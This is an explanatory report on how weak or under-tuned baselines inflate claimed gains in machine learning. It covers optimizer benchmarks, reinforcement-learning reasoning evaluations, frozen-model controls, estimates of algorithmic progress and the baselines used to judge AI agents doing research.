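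Under-tuning a new method can hide a real gain, as happened with xQuAD in search research and with Muon. Muon's original version applied no weight decay to the weight matrices. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that adding it made Muon much better at all three model sizes they tried. In one set of small-batch experiments, the original version did worse than AdamW, while the version with weight decay was the best optimizer in the shortest runs.

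Semenov and colleagues trained about 2,900 models, with up to 720 million parameters, and ranked the optimizers differently. AdEMAMix and MARS, which refine AdamW's averaging of gradients, performed best, and at the largest size AdamW overtook SOAP in longer runs. Wen and colleagues attributed the difference mostly to batch size. Semenov and colleagues had tuned most thoroughly with batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues had used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which AdEMAMix and MARS help to smooth. That explanation doesn't fit MARS well, since Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with small batches and improved with larger ones. Wen and colleagues had not tested AdEMAMix.

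Batch size explains even less of the disagreement at 720 million parameters, where Semenov and colleagues used batches of a million tokens. Wen and colleagues pointed to tuning instead. Their best learning rates at a similar size were 0.004 to 0.008, while Semenov's group had used 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models. Both groups had set out to tune everything carefully but still disagreed about which optimizers were best.

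Later results are more favourable to the matrix-based optimizers. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, traced part of the problem to weight decay, which indirectly controls how quickly a weight matrix changes direction. Their fix, Hyperball, rescales each matrix to its original overall size after every step and fixes the size of the step. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's speedup was 1.2 to 1.3 with Hyperball and about 1.1 without it. Some of this gain may come from Hyperball, since the AdamW baseline didn't use it. In a public contest to train a small model in the fewest steps, Hyperball reduced AdamW's steps from 5,625 to 4,875 but left Muon's at 3,325. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball had a final loss 0.04 below AdamW's, but Wen and colleagues chose the settings for both runs by hand.

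The largest comparison comes from the chip company NVIDIA. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 72 billion parameters, with about 8 billion active per token, on trillions of tokens. SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW, and they still trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, at which AdamW deteriorated. The advantage is therefore unlikely to disappear in large models. The study is weaker evidence about the size of the speedup, because Khona and colleagues set the learning rates by a rule of thumb, matching the typical size of each optimizer's updates, instead of tuning each optimizer separately.

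Token counts also leave out the extra time that matrix operations take. Wen and colleagues cited evidence that good code keeps that extra time below 10% per step. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the standard version of Muon with AdamW on small language and vision models, using one processor. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 comparisons with equal data, but AdamW did better on language when they were compared by training time, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of the total. Limited tuning also hurt Muon more. With one setting picked at random from a fixed list, the expected shortfall on the validation measure was 13.66% for Muon and 7.52% for AdamW.

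### Reinforcement learning and under-scored starting models

After pretraining, developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to problems, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. The baseline is the same model before this training, so researchers don't have to tune a rival method, but they do have to test the starting model properly. In 2025, two analyses with one author in common showed that many had not done so.

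*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. One reported gains from training on a single example, three used the model's own confidence as the reward, and another, *Spurious Rewards*, reported large gains even from random rewards. In most of the seven, the starting model's score was well below its developer's figure or the result of a standardised test. In several, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did in a proper test.

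A model that can answer a question may still get no credit if the prompt has the wrong format, the program that extracts the final answer misses it, or the output limit cuts the model off before it finishes. Training then raises the score partly by adapting the model to the test setup. Chandak and colleagues argued that better prompts and settings could have achieved much of this without training.

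*Spurious Rewards* gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, a baseline score of about 49% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It reported gains over that baseline of 28.8 points from correct rewards, 21.4 from random ones and 16.4 from rewarding only the format of the answer. A standardised test put the baseline at 64.3%, which reduces the gains to roughly 14, 6 and 1 points.

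Those smaller figures may be too low. Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and did not retest the trained models, so a better test might have raised those models' scores too. Their analysis shows that the original evidence was inadequate, but not how large the real gains were. The results also depend on the model. *Spurious Rewards* itself reported that the rewards that worked for Qwen often failed for other model families, and in *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute conflicting conclusions of this kind to how well the model already suits the task.

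The 64.3% came from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which did retest trained models. It ran them through one testing program on the same kind of hardware, with suitable prompts and settings tuned for each model. One popular reasoning test, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), has only 30 problems a year in the version the paper used, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and changing only the random seed moved scores on AIME 2024 by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters moved scores by up to 8 points.

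DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. With no change to the model, the best of 20 runs would be expected to score about nine points above that average. The table compares this model with four that other teams made from it by reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024, reported | AIME 2024, retest | AIME 2025, retest |
|---|---|---|---|
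| Starting model | – | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 24.7 |
| II-Thought | 34.2 | 32.0 | 24.0 |
| FastCuRL | 43.1 | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 30.3 |

Open-RS3's apparent lead almost disappeared, but DeepScaleR kept a gain of about eight points on both years' tests. In a revised version of the paper, Hochlehnert and colleagues added an analysis of statistical significance, which averaged each model's results on every problem and compared the models problem by problem. DeepScaleR and FastCuRL improved significantly on many of the tests, and Nemotron-RR, a newer model, improved more robustly than either. Open-RS, STILL-3 and Light-R1 did not improve significantly.

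Reinforcement learning helped more when the starting model had not already learned from a stronger model's reasoning. Three methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% on MATH-500 to between 76.5% and 79.4%, but Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version was already available and scored 82.9%. The gains also carried over poorly to newer problems. LIMR, one of the three methods, raised the score by ten points on AIME 2024 but lowered it by one on AIME 2025. Training models to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning gave more consistent gains. One such model, OpenThinker, gained about 18 points on both AIME tests.

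### A frozen model as a control

An average score cannot show whether training taught a model to solve new problems or made it more reliable on ones it could already solve occasionally. Some researchers therefore count "expanded" problems, which the starting model never solved in a fixed number of attempts and the trained model solved at least once. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked this measure by testing the same model twice, with no training in between. In the first test, Qwen3-8B had 128 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems and never solved 25 of them. In the second, it solved seven of those 25, once each.

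These were lucky attempts at problems the model could solve very rarely. A model with a one in 200 chance of success per attempt will fail all 128 attempts with probability 0.995¹²⁸, or about 53%. If it does, the next 128 attempts have a 47% chance of including at least one success, which will count as a new ability.

A frozen copy of the model works like the untreated group in a medical trial. Researchers give it every test they give the trained model, and because it has learned nothing, any change in its results must come from the measurement. The trained model's results have to change by more than that before researchers credit the training. Xu and colleagues also found that one frozen comparison was not enough. Requiring two successes instead of one eliminated all seven false expansions in that comparison. But they had tested the starting model eleven times during their experiments, and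 across the resulting 110 ordered pairs of tests, the stricter rule still counted 5.8% of unsolved problems as newly solved.

They replaced the rule with a statistical test. For each problem, they pooled the 1,408 attempts from the eleven evaluations and used Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability that chance alone would produce at least as large an increase in successes. They adjusted the results for the number of problems tested. When they held out each frozen evaluation in turn and treated it as if it came from a trained model, the procedure detected no improvements.

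Xu and colleagues then compared several ways of training the model. In distillation, it learned from correct answers written by a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. In self-training, it learned from its own answers, selected either for being correct or for matching the majority of its attempts. Another version used the majority vote as a reward for reinforcement learning. On the 22 problems that the starting model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, distillation produced 8 to 11 significant improvements per run, and the forms of self-training produced none to two. Distillation also raised average accuracy by 13 to 16 points, while training on majority-vote answers changed it by −1.5 to +3.3 points.

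The evidence for entirely new abilities is weaker, even for distillation. On the ten problems the starting model had never solved, distillation improved results on five across its three runs, and all forms of self-training together improved results on two. This difference is not significant. The study covers one model and only three short rounds of training, so it cannot show that longer self-training would fail.

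The frozen control also helped reveal damage that average scores had hidden. On 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, training the model on its own correct answers raised mean accuracy by 5.6 points. But after training, the model usually failed 106 problems that it had usually solved before. The frozen model had a median of eight such reversals.

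## What vanishing gains mean for measuring AI progress

Researchers have rerun experiments in only a small part of machine learning, but two wider counts, in graph learning and fluid simulation, suggest that weak baselines are still common. Weak baselines distort some measures of AI progress much more than others.

### How common weak baselines are

Graph learning trains models on data made of nodes and links, such as research papers and the citations between them. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one result was significantly worse than a score another paper had already published for the same method.

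Chance probably accounts for part of that figure, because Ritzert counted a paper if it had even one poor result and did not correct for the number of comparisons. The significance test wrongly marks a sound result as worse about 2.5% of the time, so a paper with 30 sound results would have a 53% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent. Where neither paper gave a measure of spread, Ritzert counted any difference as significant. The automatic extraction may also have matched some results from different test procedures.

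Many of the gaps were large, though. In 38.5% of cases, the best published score for the baseline was at least halfway between the score the paper reported for it and the best score by any method. Such a paper might report 70 for its baseline when the record was 80 and someone had already published a score of at least 75 with the same baseline. The problem was less common on a group of datasets with a public leaderboard, the kind of resource Armstrong and colleagues had tried to give search researchers.

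In fluid simulation, researchers train neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical solvers, the programs that serve as baselines. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver, and judged that 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline. A standard solver can give a rougher answer in less time, so a fair comparison has to hold either accuracy or running time equal. In many articles, researchers had instead timed a fairly inaccurate network against a solver set to high accuracy. In others, they had picked a slow solver when a much faster one existed.

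McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver did better in seven. One network reported as 12 times faster was actually at least 35 times slower. In another case, a thousandfold speedup shrank to sevenfold.

Neither count measures how many gains would vanish in a rerun. Ritzert did not rerun anything, and an understated baseline does not undermine a paper's main claim if the new method also beats the best published score. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten articles, all with weak baselines, and the new method lost its advantage in seven. They mostly chose highly cited articles on simple problems, so that rate may not hold for the other 50.

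### Gains, records and computation

Researchers measure progress by the gain a paper reports over its baseline, the best score reached on a fixed test, or the computation needed to reach a fixed score. A weak baseline inflates the reported gain but not the new method's score. If a method scores 80 and tuning would raise its baseline from 70 to 79, the real gain is one point instead of ten, but the method still scores 80. Search researchers noticed the problem in their field because papers kept reporting gains while the best scores stayed flat.

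Best scores are too high if researchers pick the luckiest of many test runs, or if the model saw the test questions in training. They also don't show what caused an improvement. In metric learning, for example, some of the gains credited to new loss functions came from a better network.

Record scores on general AI tests have recently risen by far more than lucky runs could explain. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

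Fable 5.2 could use tools, while the 2025 models answered without them. The test also included only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, which lowered the first scores. Later models may have been trained on some of the published questions. These differences make the size of the rise uncertain. But neither score is measured against a baseline, so poor tuning of an older method could not have caused the rise.

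METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their time horizon, the length of task a model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour estimate comes from a newer, harder set of tasks, all with checkable answers. Models did worse on work that needed judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

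Time horizons do have a baseline of a kind, since each task's length is the time human testers took to do it. If the testers were too slow by the same factor on short and long tasks, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time is still right. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that an error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend could still be biased if METR's testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

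The difficulty of doubling the length of tasks an AI can complete also depends on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to calculate that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

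Algorithmic progress occurs when better methods reduce, over time, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of training. Most estimates of algorithmic progress come from lists of published models. Some researchers choose a score and track how much computation the most efficient models needed to reach it. Others fit a statistical model to scores, computation and release dates.

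Algorithmic progress is the improvement that extra computation does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth left after accounting for capital and labour. Better data and better tuning therefore count as algorithmic progress too, unless researchers separate them out.

In the estimates collected in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 1.1 to 300 per year. The newsletter's best guess, which includes training after pretraining, is a factor of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The range is wide partly because some studies assume all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to a critique by Whitfill that the newsletter takes seriously, the true growth rate could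 be as low as one-ninth of one such study's estimate.

An under-tuned older method makes algorithmic progress look too fast. Suppose a method from 2017 needs 10¹⁸ FLOPs to reach some loss when properly tuned, and a method from 2023 needs 10¹⁷. The gain is a factor of 10 over six years, or 1.47 a year. Now suppose that somebody reruns the old method with a poor learning rate, and its loss is 5% too high at every budget. (Loss here means the part above the minimum that no model can get below.) If this loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.067), where C is the amount of computation, the old method needs extra computation to make up the difference, by a factor of

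1.05^(1/0.067) ≈ 2.07

The measured gain is now 20.7 instead of 10, or 1.66 a year. A 5% error in loss has doubled the apparent gain.

If developers in 2017 used poor learning rates, then better tuning was part of the progress made by 2023, and an estimate based on published models should include it. Crediting the whole factor of 20.7 to the new method would be a mistake.

### Tracing the gains to particular innovations

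In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had made language model pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find out where this gain came from. In small transformers, they replaced modern components with older ones and measured how much more computation the model needed. Most of the modern components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, gave a gain of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the gains partly overlapped, as they had in search research.

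Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, with up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with computation. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the budget they used for 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the table gives each gain's share of the logarithm of the total.

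| Innovation | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other innovations counted | 2.6× | 12% |

The first two innovations, which account for 88% of the total, produce larger gains at larger scales. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the whole gain could be as little as 20-fold. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions may therefore have come from developers using a few inventions at ever larger scales. The roughly 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and the earlier figure of 22,000 remains unexplained, though better data may be one cause.

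The Chinchilla gain is partly the correction of a badly tuned baseline. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of their extra computation on larger models, while the Chinchilla study of 2022 recommended increasing model size and data equally. Later researchers traced the 2020 advice to flaws in its experiments, such as very small models and a fixed warm-up period for the learning rate. A developer who had never followed the 2020 advice would not have gained the factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many developers used.

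The 3,360 figure is very uncertain because it depends on the difference between two fitted exponents, 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. Changing that difference by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs held fixed. If the LSTM was under-tuned by the same percentage at every size, the gain is too large by a constant factor, as in the worked example. If its tuning got worse with size, the LSTM would appear to scale worse than it does, and the extrapolation would magnify the error.

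Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design, but they found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs and accept that better settings might narrow the gap. As a precedent, they mention that researchers long thought SGD, a simpler optimizer, was much worse than Adam for training transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that made SGD perform nearly as well.

Even the rate of progress depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. These models gain about 63% in efficiency each year relative to LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. This result assumes that the advantage of mixture-of-experts is the same at every scale. Forethought's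 *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found the advantage grew with computation and put it at 7 and 20 times for large compute budgets.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a separate analysis of benchmark scores, also finds that scale plays a large role. The computation used to train the top-scoring models rose nearly 5,000-fold, far more than the estimated gains from shared algorithms or from individual companies' know-how.

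### Newer experiments with data and fixed targets

Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models using combinations of public model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, six years of better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

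Multiplying those two factors gives about 44. But when Patel and Han changed the data and the recipe together, they measured a gain of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 over six years. The gap is another reason not to multiply separately measured gains, although noisy benchmark scores may explain some of it.

Patel and Han retuned the learning rate for the older recipes and checked, at one budget, that the rates they used were at or near the best. They did not search most other settings, and they expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their error bars. They also caution that many new designs may have been valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which small experiments can't measure.

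A public contest can measure efficiency gains without letting researchers choose a weak baseline. In the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, and each new record has to beat the previous one. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, combined these records with the history of GPT-2, a 2019 model of similar size, and estimated an efficiency gain of about 1.6 times a year. The starting point can still be weak, so early entries may gain by removing obvious inefficiencies, but later competitors cannot claim those gains again. Some of the tricks work only at this model size, and years of competition on one target may have produced methods that suit it unusually well.

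The small-scale results of about 1.6 times a year are well below the 2.8 times a year implied by Ho and colleagues. The close agreement between Patel and Han's figure and the speedrun's is partly a coincidence, because only the former includes better data. Still, both results suggest that estimates from large published models are a poor guide to what better methods achieve when computation stays fixed.

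### When AI agents do the research

AI agents can now test many versions of a program without human help, so the choice of baseline matters for their results too. In *AutoTuneBench* (Chen, 2026), agents sped up kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a graphics chip. The best version of one kernel ran 10.6 times faster than a naive first draft, but only 2.03 times faster than the fair baseline the search started from, and the smaller figure is the speedup an engineering team already using that baseline would get.

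Chen also tested the agent on KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing tasks. The agent produced a correct kernel for 51% of them, but the median speedup over PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, was 1.0001. A search that made random changes served as a control. On a task where any competent attempt soon reaches the hardware's limit, random search matched the agent's best time, but the agent was more reliable. It produced 11 to 14 usable attempts out of 20, compared with three for random search.

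*RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with methods from recent papers in 18 research fields. One agent turned each paper into a small task with a simple starting solution. Another reimplemented the paper's method from its text, and this version's score became the baseline. Four models had three sessions each on 120 tasks, and at least one model beat the baseline on 68 of the tasks.

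To compare tasks, Wang and colleagues put every score on a common scale:

normalised score = (score − starting score) / (target score − starting score)

The target is an ideal result that may be impossible to reach. In a weather-estimation task, the starting solution had an error of 1.786, the reproduced method 1.390 and the target 1.156. The reproduced method, which served as the baseline, closed 63% of the gap between the starting solution and the target, so it scored 0.63. The median baseline score was 0.46 in tasks where an agent won and 0.76 in tasks where none did.

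The agents may have won because the baselines were poor versions of the published methods, or because those problems had more room for improvement. The two medians cannot show which, since a low baseline score is easier to beat in either case. Several details support the first explanation. A reproduction had to beat only the simple starting solution to be accepted, while the models had twelve sessions per task between them and needed to win only one. Human experts were also more critical of how faithfully the tasks followed the papers than of how much room they left for improvement.

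However, a model classified 95% of the winning sessions as involving more than adjusting parameters, so under-tuning alone is unlikely to explain most of the wins. No human checked these labels, though, and a reimplementation can be weak in other ways, such as by omitting a step that the paper doesn't describe. Both explanations probably contribute. Running the original code, or giving the reproducing agent as many sessions as its competitors, would help separate them. Wang and colleagues do not treat a win as an advance on the original research problem, because they simplified the tasks to fit a small computing budget.

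To speed up AI research, AI has to improve on what researchers already use. Beating naive code or a quick reimplementation doesn't show that it does. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), used a better comparison. It randomly assigned people to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up the same training script. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those using Opus 4.6, a 1.8x speedup. Because the baseline was an older AI model, the result doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. It also covers only one task.

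Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI may have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That claim is much broader than a speedup on one script, because research also involves choosing problems and waiting for large experiments. Scale may also limit the effect of automated research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that if new algorithms help mainly at large scale, even a sudden, large improvement in them will bring limited gains until developers have enough computation to use them.
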